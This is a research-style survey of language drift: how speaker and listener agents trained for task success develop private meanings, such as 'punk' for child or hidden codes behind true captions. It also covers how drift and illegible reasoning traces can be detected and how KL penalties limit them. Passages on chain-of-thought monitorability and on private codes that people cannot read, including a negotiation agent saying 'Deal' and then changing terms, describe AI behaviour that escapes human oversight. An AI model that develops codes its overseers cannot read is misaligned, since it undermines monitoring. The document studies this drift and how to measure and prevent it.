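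Detecting semantic drift requires information about the subject of the message. Lazaridou and colleagues used an image-captioning model to compute $\log p(m \mid i)$, the log probability of the message $m$ given the target image $i$. They also measured how many words the message shared with captions people had written for that image.

In pragmatic drift, the partner draws a conclusion that a human reader would not draw from the same message, even if the message is fluent and true. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the artificial listener chose the right picture. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair might have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or even for a difference in pixel brightness. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target, so its messages were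 certain to pass the checks on fluency and truth. Those checks also leave out the other picture, and the sentence was useless to a person because it described both.

As a stand-in for a direct measure, Lazaridou and colleagues subtracted people's success rate from the training partner's:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{partner}} - A_{\text{human}}$$

Lu and colleagues describe a similar third type, functional drift, in which language leads to unexpected actions. Their example is an agent that agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade. Some of Facebook's agents did something similar, writing "Deal" and then proposing new terms.

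### The translation game

Lee and colleagues chose translation from French to German through English because it let them check the language at every step. They used about 30,000 images, each with a caption in French, English and German. They based the reward on the human German caption and used the human English caption only to score the speaker's English after training. Both agents had first learned to translate using transcripts of TED talks, so the captions were new to them.

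The speaker's reward was the log probability of the correct German, and the listener's own training raised the same quantity. The listener could therefore adapt to whatever the speaker sent, and the speaker could exploit what the listener had learned.

Training did not reward the speaker for ending a sentence, so it tended to repeat the same word and its messages became very long. Extra words lower BLEU whatever their quality, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of its French source.

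Even with this limit, English BLEU fell by nearly 15 points and German BLEU rose by about 8, averaged over three runs. Most of the gain in German did not require drift. When the researchers froze the speaker and trained only the listener, German BLEU rose by about 6 points, to 22.37. Training the speaker as well added about 2 more points.

A lower BLEU score could also come from good paraphrases, since "a toddler" gets no credit where the reference has "a small child". Lee and colleagues therefore checked how often the speaker produced particular kinds of words and punctuation that appeared in the human English. It produced only 22 per cent of the instances of "to" and 36 per cent of the full stops, while a speaker with a fluency term in its reward produced 55 and 84 per cent. The two speakers hardly differed on nouns (38 and 39 per cent) or verbs (17 and 18 per cent), so the damage specific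 to training without the fluency term was mostly to function words and punctuation.

The speaker also began to repeat words within sentences. The average number of different words and word fragments in a sentence fell from 12.0 to 9.2, although the total number of different ones across the development captions rose from 2,867 to 3,197. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The listener turned this into a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. It recovered "man", which was missing from the message, but got the jacket wrong.

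The speaker wrote "punk" for 15 of the 35 development captions whose human English contained "child". For a toddler eating a snack at a table, it wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", and the listener produced German for a child at a table reading a book. The new meaning of "punk" reached the listener even though much of the rest of the caption was lost. Random damage to the speaker's vocabulary would probably have replaced "child" with many different words. Lee and colleagues report this substitution for one trained model, so it shows that a speaker and listener can settle on a new meaning, but not how often they do.

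Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment but replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes the listener's error back through the message to the speaker, and drift appeared again. English BLEU fell from 29.39 to 14.5, and the perplexity of the messages under a model trained on captions rose from about 12 to about 200. To check meaning, they had a separate program use each message to find the right image among 20. Its success rate fell from 21.9 to 9.7 per cent, where guessing would give 5. The program did poorly even on the undrifted messages, so this score can show a large loss of meaning but probably not a small one.

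The repeat experiment also showed how much BLEU depends on length. With message length limited, English BLEU fell only to 23.41, but perplexity rose to about 150. On BLEU alone, the limit would have seemed to prevent more than half of the drift.

Lu and colleagues also checked the automatic scores against the opinions of 22 people, who compared pairs of English sentences. They preferred sentences from the speaker before task training to those from the drifted speaker 84 per cent of the time when they saw only the English and judged mainly on fluency, and 75 per cent of the time when they also saw the French original and could take meaning into account.

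### The image game

Lazaridou and colleagues used a version of the reference game with 10,000 cartoon scenes and about six human captions for each. After learning to caption single pictures, the speaker had to describe a target picture to a listener, which chose between the target and one other picture, the distractor. Both agents received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. In the simplest version, the speaker's network still received only the target, so it learned about distractors only through the reward.

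Before training agents this way, the researchers tested the game on people. In the harder pairs, where the two pictures were similar, people given a randomly chosen human caption of the target picked correctly 81 per cent of the time. When a human speaker who could see both pictures chose the caption, that rose to 97 per cent. Ordinary English was therefore good enough for the task without a code.

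Each speaker then played with three kinds of listener. The joint listener had trained alongside the speaker. The fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions chosen to tell the two pictures apart, and its parameters no longer changed. The human listeners made 400 choices for each speaker, and the researchers mixed messages from similar speakers so that people could not adapt to any one speaker.

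| Speaker, on difficult pairs | Log probability of message | Log probability given the image | Word overlap with human captions | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioning, then task reward | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Invented code | – | – | – | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |

Success with the partner rose by only 5 points, while success with people fell by 16. People still did better than chance, perhaps because even a message that repeats "camping" suggests a picture with a tent.

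Message length cannot explain most of the fall in log probability to −442, although it contributes because the score is a sum over words, so longer messages score lower. Even if every message had 25 words, the length of the longest human caption, the average would be about −18 per word, which is a probability of one in tens of millions for a typical word.

The speaker with the invented code started with 100 meaningless symbols and no English. It did better with its partner than any other speaker in the comparison, but people could only guess. Choosing the speaker that did best with its partner would therefore have meant choosing the one that people could not understand.

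The semantic score can indicate semantic drift only in messages that are still reasonably fluent. A string of repeated words is an unlikely caption for any picture, so its log probability given the image falls along with its log probability without the image.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted which messages people would understand, separately for each of nine speakers, including several with safeguards against drift. Word overlap with human captions was a significant predictor for six speakers, and general log probability was for three. Log probability given the image, which was meant to measure semantic drift, was not a significant predictor for any of them. The fixed listener did predict human success, which makes it a useful substitute when people are too slow or expensive to consult.

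The gap between partner and people can also mislead, since it is not zero for undrifted English. When the messages were random human captions, people chose correctly 81 per cent of the time and the joint listener only 74 per cent, a gap of −7 points, because people understand English better than a small network does. A speaker could therefore drift quite far before its gap rose above zero. Poor grammar and wrong words also lower people's success, so a large gap is evidence of pragmatic drift only if the messages pass the other checks.

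### A toy language with a known dictionary

Lu and colleagues also used a much simpler game, in which every word is either right or wrong. An object has five properties, such as colour or shape, and each property has five possible values, which gives 3,125 objects. The language has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and a message consists of five words. If $o_1$ to $o_5$ are the object's values, each from 1 to 5, the correct message is

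$$L(o) = [\,o_1,\; 5+o_2,\; 10+o_3,\; 15+o_4,\; 20+o_5\,]$$

For example, the object (3, 1, 5, 2, 4) has the message 3, 6, 15, 17, 24. The listener reads the message and tries to name all five values.

The language score is the share of words that match the dictionary, and the task score is the share of values that the listener gets right. Suppose the speaker sends 7 instead of 6, but the listener has learned to read 7 in that position as the first value. The task score for this object is then 100 per cent, while the language score is 80 per cent.

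The researchers taught the agents the language with only ten objects, because agents given more examples solved the whole game and left nothing for task training to improve. They then trained the agents on the task with another 30 objects and tested them on the remaining 3,085 or so. The task and language scores both started at about 65 per cent. With task training alone, both rose on the test objects, but the task score ended higher, so the listener was identifying some values from the wrong words.

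The agents in this game had learned the language imperfectly, and task training corrected some of their mistakes while introducing new conventions. Their language score rose, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the drift.

Because the dictionary is so small, Lu and colleagues could also follow a single word during training. For one value, the speaker at first gave the highest probability to the correct word, number 22. Word 21, which belongs to another value of the same property, gradually overtook it.

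### What each game can show

The toy game measures drift exactly, but its language has almost no grammar and no synonyms or ambiguity. The speaker also has to convey every property, so the listener has nothing to infer. Pragmatic drift cannot occur on its own, because any private meaning shows up as a wrong word.

The translation game uses real sentences and shows both what the speaker meant and what the listener understood, so it is the best of the three for finding a changed word such as "punk". Its main weakness is that no person has to act on the English. The raters in the repeat experiment judged which of two sentences was better, but nobody tested whether a human translator could produce the right German from the drifted messages.

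In the image game, people have to act on the messages, so only this game can reveal that the agents have given a fluent, true sentence a private meaning. It is less useful for finding the cause of a failure, because a person who picks the wrong picture may have been confused by the grammar, misled by a word, or given a caption that fits both pictures. With only two pictures, a random guess is also right half the time.

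Few researchers have shown drifted messages to people in this way. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, reports that most studies relied on automatic scores such as BLEU and negative log-likelihood, which is used to compute perplexity. These scores would not have detected a case like "Mike has a hat".

### Having outside models read the text

Large language models can now stand in for the human reader. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had models play a reference game with ten images. They instructed GPT-4o to invent a concise language for the images, then gave its messages to a listener that knew about the language and to one that took them for ordinary English. The uninformed listener's accuracy was about 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points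 lower on scenes of geometric shapes. This gap measures how much of a pair's success depends on knowledge that an outsider lacks. The researchers changed no parameters, so the invented language is not language drift, but the same comparison would work for a speaker that had drifted in training.

Reasoning traces have no ordinary listener, because the model writes them for itself. Sullivan and Koller took traces from school mathematics problems, cut each one at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three small outside models guess the final answer from the text up to each cut. If a trace has already worked out that the notebooks cost $12 and the pens $4, an outside model should be able to guess the answer, 16, before the trace gives it. The outside models did not see the question, so they could not solve the problem themselves. A guess scored a point if it matched the original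 model's answer, even when that answer was wrong, because the aim was to measure how easy the reasoning was to follow.

Sullivan and Koller also compared versions of each model with similar accuracy, since a confused trace is hard to follow even in perfect English. In a second test, the readers were copies of the same model from other training runs. The test compares how well these copies understand a trace with how well similar readers understand one another's traces after imitation training. If the copies do better, the runs have probably drifted in the same direction, and if they do worse, each run has probably developed its own habits.

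The three models used as outside readers are an imperfect measure of human language, because they had also been through further training and may have drifted themselves. Sullivan and Koller argue that three different models are very unlikely to have drifted in the same way, so their average roughly approximates human language. This argument is weaker if common training methods cause many models to drift in similar ways.

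Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a related test in which a weaker model sees a problem and part of a stronger model's trace, then continues the trace and tries to solve the problem. The weaker model's average accuracy over all cut-off points measures how useful the trace is to it. A trace could score well by stating the answer early, but the ranking of the stronger models changed little when the researchers left out the portions in which the answer had already appeared. A low score can have causes other than drift, because a trace in plain English that skips steps is also of little use to a weaker model.

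*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures the legibility of a reasoning trace separately from its coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed. A language model scores each from 0 to 4. To test this grader, the researchers damaged good traces. Encoding the text, translating it into a made-up language or swapping words for random ones cut legibility from nearly 100 per cent of the maximum to between 0 and 50 per cent. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

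The damage in these tests was obvious. A trace in which a familiar word had acquired a new meaning could still read smoothly and get the top legibility score, just as "the tent is in the tree" passes a fluency test.

Text may also be illegible for reasons unrelated to training. Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) that several models, including DeepSeek's R1, often wrote illegible traces. For *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the experiment with the same questions and grading model but used a different company to host R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20 per cent to zero, and R1 answered more questions correctly. Jose accepted that a faulty hosting set-up had contaminated the original results. Researchers who want to attribute strange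 text to training therefore need to use the same software to run the model before and after training.

None of these readers directly checks whether individual words have kept their meanings. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes such a check for groups of agents. The agents see the same events and state whether a given term applies to each, and the group may rely on the term only if the agents rarely disagree about it. Repeating the check later shows whether the term's meaning has shifted for some agents. However, two agents that had both learned to call a child a "punk" would agree every time, so the check can detect drift from human usage only if a person, or a model that took no part in the training, also answers.

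## Why does training for task success change what words mean?

The task reward depends on what the listener does, and the listener can still act correctly when the speaker misuses words, as long as both misuse them in the same way. The agents therefore get no more reward for using English than for using a scrambled version of it that they share. Whether they keep using English depends on how firmly they have learned it when task training starts, and on what else in the training pushes them away from it.

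### Swapping two words

Suppose a speaker has to tell a listener whether to pick up a hat or a ball. Now let the two words change places in both agents, so that the speaker writes "ball" for the hat and the listener picks up the hat when it reads "ball". Every game ends exactly as it did before. The formula for the expected reward shows why:

$$J = \sum_x p(x)\sum_m \pi(m\mid x)\sum_a \lambda(a\mid m)\,R(x,a)$$

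Object $x$ appears with probability $p(x)$, the speaker sends message $m$ with probability $\pi(m \mid x)$, and the listener responds with action $a$ with probability $\lambda(a \mid m)$. The reward $R(x,a)$ depends on the object and the action, but not on the message. If both agents make the same swaps between words, the sum over $m$ contains the same terms in a different order, so the expected reward $J$ does not change.

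With ten objects and ten words, 3,628,800 one-to-one codes earn the maximum reward, and English is only one of them. A penalty for each word sent would make some of these codes score higher than others, but it would favour short messages whether or not they were in English. Sullivan and Koller's proofs about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) similarly rely on the reward not depending on wording.

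Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied the trouble such ties cause when agents meet a new partner. In one of their games, two players each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a score of 1 and a tenth gives 0.9. Two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine score only 0.11 on average, so they do better to choose the 0.9 lever. A person who reads a drifted message is in the same position as a stranger. Swapping the labels of the nine equal levers is an example of what researchers call a symmetry, which *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines as a renaming of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rewards and workings unchanged.

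Large language models can also fail to agree on one of two equally good conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one model saw a cat or a dog and signalled to another with a light. "On" could mean either animal, and either convention would earn 10 points if both models used it. The first model could also show its partner the animal for a guaranteed 5 points. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" usually means the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it naturally means the dog. The game shows that a convention can seem obvious to one agent and not to another, though it is not an example of language drift because the models' parameters did not change.

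In language drift the agents do have something to break the tie, because both start with English.

### A game with two words

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out when that head start is enough. Let $s$ be the probability that the speaker names an object in the English way, and $l$ the probability that the listener reads a word in the English way. The pair succeeds if both follow English or if both reverse it:

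$$J = sl + (1-s)(1-l)$$

If $s$ and $l$ are both 0.9, the pair succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If both are 0.1, it also succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each number in the direction that raises $J$, uses these slopes:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 2l - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l} = 2s - 1$$

The slope of the reward for each agent depends only on how the other agent behaves. If the listener gives words their English meanings more than half the time, training makes the speaker more likely to use those meanings too. Otherwise, it makes the speaker less likely to use them.

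If $s = 0.6$ and $l = 0.3$, the speaker leans towards English and the listener leans more strongly the other way. The slope is −0.4 for $s$ and +0.2 for $l$. If each step is one tenth of the slope, the first three steps lower $s$ to 0.56, 0.52 and 0.49 and raise $l$ to 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34. Once $s$ is below one half, the slope for $l$ is negative too, and both numbers fall. By the thirteenth step both are zero, and the pair succeeds every time with the meanings of the two words reversed.

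Adding and subtracting the two updates shows that each step of this size multiplies $s + l - 1$ by 1.2 and $s - l$ by 0.8, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The agents grow more alike and move towards whichever code they favoured on balance at the start, which is English if $s + l$ starts above 1 and the reversed code if it starts below 1. Jacob and colleagues prove this for infinitely small steps. If $s + l$ starts at exactly 1, both probabilities move towards 0.5 and the agents end up guessing.

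A firm hold on English by one agent can therefore make up for a poor one by the other. With $s = 0.9$ and $l = 0.2$, the speaker slips to about three quarters while the listener catches up, and then both climb to 1. Real networks usually compute probabilities with a function that flattens near 0 and 1. This makes firmly held words slower to change still, but the dividing line stays where it is. Firmly learned words thus tend to survive, and weakly learned ones are at risk. (Jacob and colleagues also prove that a suitable second task removes the danger in this game.)

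An experiment with colour names supports the prediction. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained a speaker and a listener on about 12,400 colour names that people had used in a reference game, then trained the pair on the task. Some names were very common in the data and others were rare. The researchers measured semantic drift as the distance between the agents' typical colour for each name and people's, in a colour space modelled on human vision. Task training raised this distance from about 10 to 40. When the researchers first duplicated examples of the rare names until each had 200, the distance after task training was 27, and the agents succeeded just as often.

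Zhang and colleagues suggest that task training strengthens names that already work, so rare ones are forgotten or absorbed into broader categories. But their counts fit a shift in meaning better than a loss of words, because the number of different names the speaker used, excluding duplicates, rose from 14 before task training to about 32 after. The averages cover different sets of names, so the fall from 40 to 27 is only a rough estimate of how much extra practice protects a given word.

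The translation experiments support this. Lu and colleagues found that their speaker produced made-up words such as "cfighting" and "acacgame" when it had to express something rare. They also found that rare words still caused problems under methods that prevented most other drift.

With more than two words, a pair can also get stuck on an imperfect code. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports simulations in which agents with no language learned to signal by simple reinforcement. With two objects, such agents almost certainly reach a perfect code. About 9 per cent of pairs failed to reach one with three objects, and about 59 per cent with eight, settling instead on codes that did not fully separate the objects.

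### When the listener does not learn

If the listener is fixed, $l$ is constant and only the speaker changes. If $l$ is above 0.5, the speaker eventually learns to use both words with their English meanings every time, even from a poor start. A listener that reads the two words correctly 60 per cent of the time is therefore enough for the speaker to learn English, but the pair then succeeds only 60 per cent of the time.

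A fixed listener that misreads English has the opposite effect, because the speaker adapts to its errors. Suppose the speaker uses English with probability 0.95 and the listener reads it correctly with probability 0.3. In joint training, the speaker would correct the listener, since the two probabilities sum to 1.25, which is above 1. If the listener is fixed, the speaker's slope is −0.4 at every step, so training moves the speaker away from English to match the listener's mistake.

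A neural listener can interpret ordinary English correctly and still make many such errors, because it also responds to text unlike anything in its training. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained listeners on descriptions of coloured shapes, such as "blue circle". They then kept one listener unchanged and rewarded a speaker when that listener picked the right image out of three. A speaker limited to the 15 word tokens in the descriptions succeeded in 90 per cent of new games with this listener and 80 per cent with listeners it had not trained with. When the speaker could use any of about 51,000 words and word fragments, only 1 per cent of its output came from the descriptions' vocabulary. It succeeded in 94 per cent of games with its own listener but 36 per cent with the others, close to the 33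 per cent expected from guessing.

The training listener made highly confident predictions even for strings it had never seen, and the speaker had found strings that happened to produce the right choice. Other listeners responded to the same strings differently. This speaker learned only from the listener's choices and did not start with any English. An agent that starts with English would be more likely to keep using it, but the reward would still favour any string that happened to make its particular listener overconfident in the right choice.

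### Spare words and unrewarded grammar

The two-word game does not explain "punk". "Child" is a common English word, so the agents in Lee and colleagues' translation experiment probably knew it well before task training, and the rule predicts that it would survive. However, the game has no spare words, unlike English, which has thousands.

Suppose the speaker has to convey a child. It writes "punk" with probability $q$ and "child" otherwise, and the listener understands "child" with probability $a$ and "punk" with probability $b$. Success is

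$$J = (1-q)\,a + q\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = b - a$$

Each time the speaker writes "punk" for a child, joint training teaches the listener to read it that way. The listener does not have to unlearn "child", and few captions are about punks, so hardly anything in training counteracts the new reading. In time $a$ and $b$ can both come close to 1. The slope for $q$ is then about zero, so the reward no longer favours either word. Swapping the meanings of two common words would take the speaker and listener through a stage in which they often fail, but a rarely needed word can take on a new meaning without such a stage. Lee and colleagues did not trace how the use of "punk" changed during training, so this is only a possible route. It would fit a speaker that used "punk" in some captions about children but not all.

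The speaker can also drop much of grammar without changing the reward, because the listener can do without it. Lee and colleagues found that task training flattened the speaker's word frequencies, and that the most common words declined the most, possibly because they help least in telling one caption from another. An equal reward doesn't by itself make the speaker drop a word, but if something else does, the reward won't bring the word back.

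One possible cause of the drift is the entropy bonus that Lee and colleagues added to the speaker's training. It encourages the speaker to spread its probability over more words, so it tries new ones. When two wordings earn the same reward, the bonus favours using both. It can't be the whole explanation, because Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, used an entropy term in the same translation game and saw little drift.

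They blame noise instead. REINFORCE estimates each slope from a sample of messages, so individual updates often point the wrong way. In the two-word game, a few unlucky batches could push a pair with $s + l = 1.05$ across the line. Where the reward is flat, errors can accumulate without limit. When Noukhovitch and colleagues used a running average of past rewards as the baseline, plain task training lowered their speaker's English BLEU only from 32.6 to 30.0, while German BLEU rose from 18.0 to 30.3. Lee and colleagues had seen English BLEU fall by almost 15 points.

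The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, and the set-ups differed in several ways. Noukhovitch and colleagues started with better translators, which should limit drift if firmly learned words survive training. They also tuned the learning rates so that the combined English and German score peaked around the end of training. They suspect that this tuning mattered most, because earlier experiments had continued after the German score levelled off, when further training could increase drift but barely improve task success. Their explanation fits the idea that much of the drift happens where the reward is flat.

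Lu and colleagues found another sign that the pressure does not go away. They protected a speaker's English with a countermeasure, switched the countermeasure off after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, and continued with the task reward alone. English BLEU fell sharply each time, while German BLEU kept rising. This suggests that English can still drift even after both agents have used it successfully for a long time.

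Sometimes the task even favours a new meaning. Jacob and colleagues trained agents on a strategy game in which an instructor chooses from 500 common human instructions and an executor moves the troops. After joint training, the executor often built a different unit from the one the instructor had named. In particular, the meaning of "swordman" shifted towards "spearman". Jacob and colleagues hypothesise that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that confused the two words tended to win more. If so, a change in meaning can start with the executor alone, and the instructor can then adapt to it.

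### Private meanings for true sentences

In the examples so far, messages drifted by becoming bad English or by misdescribing their subject. Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether agents could develop private meanings even when neither could happen. They used the speaker that could only choose among human captions of the target picture.

The researchers varied how much of the agents could change during training. In the most restricted version, the speaker learned only how to rank the captions. In the next, training could also change the speaker's image network, the part that turns a picture into numbers. In the last, it could change both agents' image networks. The listener learned alongside the speaker in every version.

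| What the task reward could change | Training partner | People | Partner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption ranking | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Ranking and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Ranking and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The more the agents could adapt, the better the partner did relative to people. Most of the change came from the partner's 8-point improvement, some of which could reflect better recognition of cartoon scenes. People's 4-point decline is small, a little under two standard errors if each figure is based on 400 choices, as in the main experiment. Still, in the last version the partner used the captions more successfully than people did, even though the captions were in the people's own language.

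"Mike has a hat", the caption that fitted both pictures, shows how this can happen. Its literal meaning didn't help the listener identify the target, but the speaker's choice of caption can still carry information. If "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is smiling" are both true of both pictures, the speaker can send the first when the target is the brighter picture and the second when it is the darker one, and the listener can learn to respond accordingly. The opposite rule would work equally well, so this is the same tie as between "hat" and "ball", but with whole sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues did not establish which feature their agents used. But if image networks can change, both agents can learn to pick out differences between pictures that a person would not think to connect with a hat.

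This is co-adaptation, in which each agent adjusts to the other's habits and the result works for the pair but not for outsiders. The incentive for it is strongest when the task requires a distinction that the pretrained language does not make. A person in the speaker's position would add a word, such as "yellow". A speaker that can only choose among finished captions cannot add a word, but it can give an existing caption a second meaning.

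### Is drift just forgetting?

A rival explanation is that drift is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. A network stores all its words in the same parameters, so an update that improves one message can damage many others. Lu and colleagues suggest this view, and Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the drift of the speaker that wrote "it is camping camping" to forgetting. Forgetting explains that case well, because the speaker's messages became less useful to people and much less fluent without any sign of a systematic new code.

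Forgetting explains other cases less well. It does not explain why "punk" so often replaced "child", or why the listener understood it. In the caption experiment, people had written the sentences, so forgetting could not have changed them, yet the partner still gained an advantage.

Noukhovitch and colleagues directly tested whether the listener forgot ordinary English as it learned to follow its partner. After joint training, they gave it human English instead of the speaker's messages. It translated this into German at least as well as a listener trained with a frozen speaker, so it had not forgotten ordinary English. The spare-word account predicts this, since a listener can learn what "punk" means to its partner and still understand "child". But the test was mild, because the speaker's English score had fallen by less than 3 points and the listener had therefore seen little drifted language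 that could have displaced the original.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Regularly training an agent on human sentences should help if it is forgetting its grammar, but would not necessarily prevent a code like the one behind "Mike has a hat", in which every message is already a human sentence.

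## Does a penalty for leaving the pretrained model keep language readable?

A KL penalty can keep an agent's messages fluent, but people may still misunderstand them. The penalty grows with the agent's distance from an anchor model, usually a frozen copy of the agent from before task training. How well the penalty works depends on its size and on whether the anchor model receives the same information as the agent. Several recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty, for reasons that have little to do with readability.

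### Reward minus distance

With the penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}[R(m)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the anchor model, and $R(m)$ is the task reward for message $m$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the anchor. In practice, the training program deducts $\beta \log(\pi(m)/\pi_0(m))$ from the reward for each message. If the trained model is 100 times as likely as the anchor to write a message, the deduction at $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46.

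The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives $R(m) = \beta\log\pi^*(m) - \beta\log\pi_0(m) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in $\pi_0$ and leaves

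$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose an agent can send a message in plain English or in gibberish that its partner understands better. The anchor gives the English a probability of 0.999 and the gibberish 0.001. The English earns a reward of 0.6 and the gibberish 1.0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives the English a weight of $0.999 \times e^{6} \approx 403$ and the gibberish $0.001 \times e^{10} \approx 22$, so the best model writes gibberish about 5 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, the weights are about 163,000 and 485,000, and the share of gibberish rises to about 75 per cent. Halving the penalty has such a large effect because $\beta$ is in the exponent.

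If the two messages earned the same reward, the exponentials would cancel, and the gibberish would stay at 0.1 per cent for any positive $\beta$. When two wordings earn equal reward, the penalty therefore favours the one more probable under the anchor.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The anchor's probabilities are the starting beliefs, the reward is the evidence, and $\beta$ determines how much the evidence counts. Without the penalty, an optimal model would write only the messages with the highest reward, and if one message scored above all others, it would write only that one. This would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues therefore credit the penalty, rather than reward maximization, with preserving a model's fluency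 and variety. They concede that their theory gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

### Rewarding likely text

A simpler idea is to add to the reward the log probability of the message under a language model. The difference from a KL penalty becomes clear when the penalty is split in two:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}[\log \pi_0(m)] + \beta H(\pi)$$

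The first term rewards text to which the anchor assigns high probability. The second, the entropy $H(\pi)$, rewards variety. Without it, the best strategy is to send the highest-scoring message every time. Suppose the anchor describes a picture as "a man in a coat" 50 per cent of the time, "a man wearing a coat" 30 per cent and "a man with a coat on" 20 per cent, and the listener performs equally well with all three. Without the entropy term, the best speaker always uses the first phrase, while with the full KL penalty it keeps the original proportions.

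In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the KL penalty to networks that generate sequences and compared the two approaches. In their main application, they trained a recurrent network on existing melodies and wanted to reward it for following rules of music theory without erasing what it had learned. They borrowed the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory that penalizes a controller for departing from a default behaviour. They reasoned, in part, that hand-written rewards are rarely complete, so a model should learn most of what it knows from data and use the reward only to correct certain properties.

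Lee and colleagues tried the simpler reward in their translation game. The speaker's English BLEU score was 27.18 before task training and 12.38 after training with the task reward alone. Adding a language model trained on Wikipedia articles raised the score after training to 21.63, and language models trained on image captions, which were closer to the sentences in the game, raised it to about 25. Performance on the task, translation into German, also improved, from 24.51 to between 26.88 and 27.67.

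The speaker also began to use common tokens more often, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in many collections of text but rare in captions. Across the development captions, it used 2,438 different words and word fragments, down from 2,867 before task training. For the old man in a black jacket, it wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a full stop and stray quotation marks. This is much better than the version that repeated "table" six times, but it omits the jacket's colour, as does the listener's German.

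The speaker in this experiment received an entropy bonus as well as a reward for likely text. With equal weights, the two would have amounted to a KL penalty against the language model, but Lee and colleagues tuned the weights separately. They also tried scoring the English after every word instead of once per sentence. This worked less well, perhaps because the speaker then learned mainly from the frequent fluency reward and too little from the rarer translation reward.

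### What the anchor model knows

The language model in that experiment could not check the translation because it received only the English message, not the French source sentence. A KL penalty has the same weakness if its anchor model does not receive the speaker's input.

Suppose a speaker has to name a hat or a ball, each of which comes up half the time. If the anchor does not receive the object as input, it assigns "hat" and "ball" a probability of 0.5 each. A speaker that always uses the right word and one that always swaps the two words then have the same divergence from the anchor, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so they receive the same penalty. If the anchor does receive the object and names it correctly 95 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.05 for correct use but 3.0 for swapped use.

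Even when the pretrained model doesn't see the input, the penalty can discourage some changes of meaning, because the model usually gives rarer words a lower probability. "Punk" is rarer than "child", so a speaker that used "punk" in every caption about a child would get a larger penalty. This protection is weak. When Lee and colleagues rewarded likely English, some words still changed their meaning, although less often than with the task reward alone.

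In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained a speaker and a listener that started with no language. The speaker described a photograph, and the listener had to find it among 128. To make the invented code more like English, they penalised its divergence from a language model trained on captions without the photographs. The listener found the right photograph 95.65 per cent of the time without the penalty and 52.51 per cent with it, while guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. A listener trained on human captions also scored 52.51 per cent, so the English-like code was about as useful to its listener as ordinary captions were to theirs. But Havrylov and Titov called the penalty only "a weak form of grounding", because "red" could still refer to blue. They did not test whether people could understand the messages.

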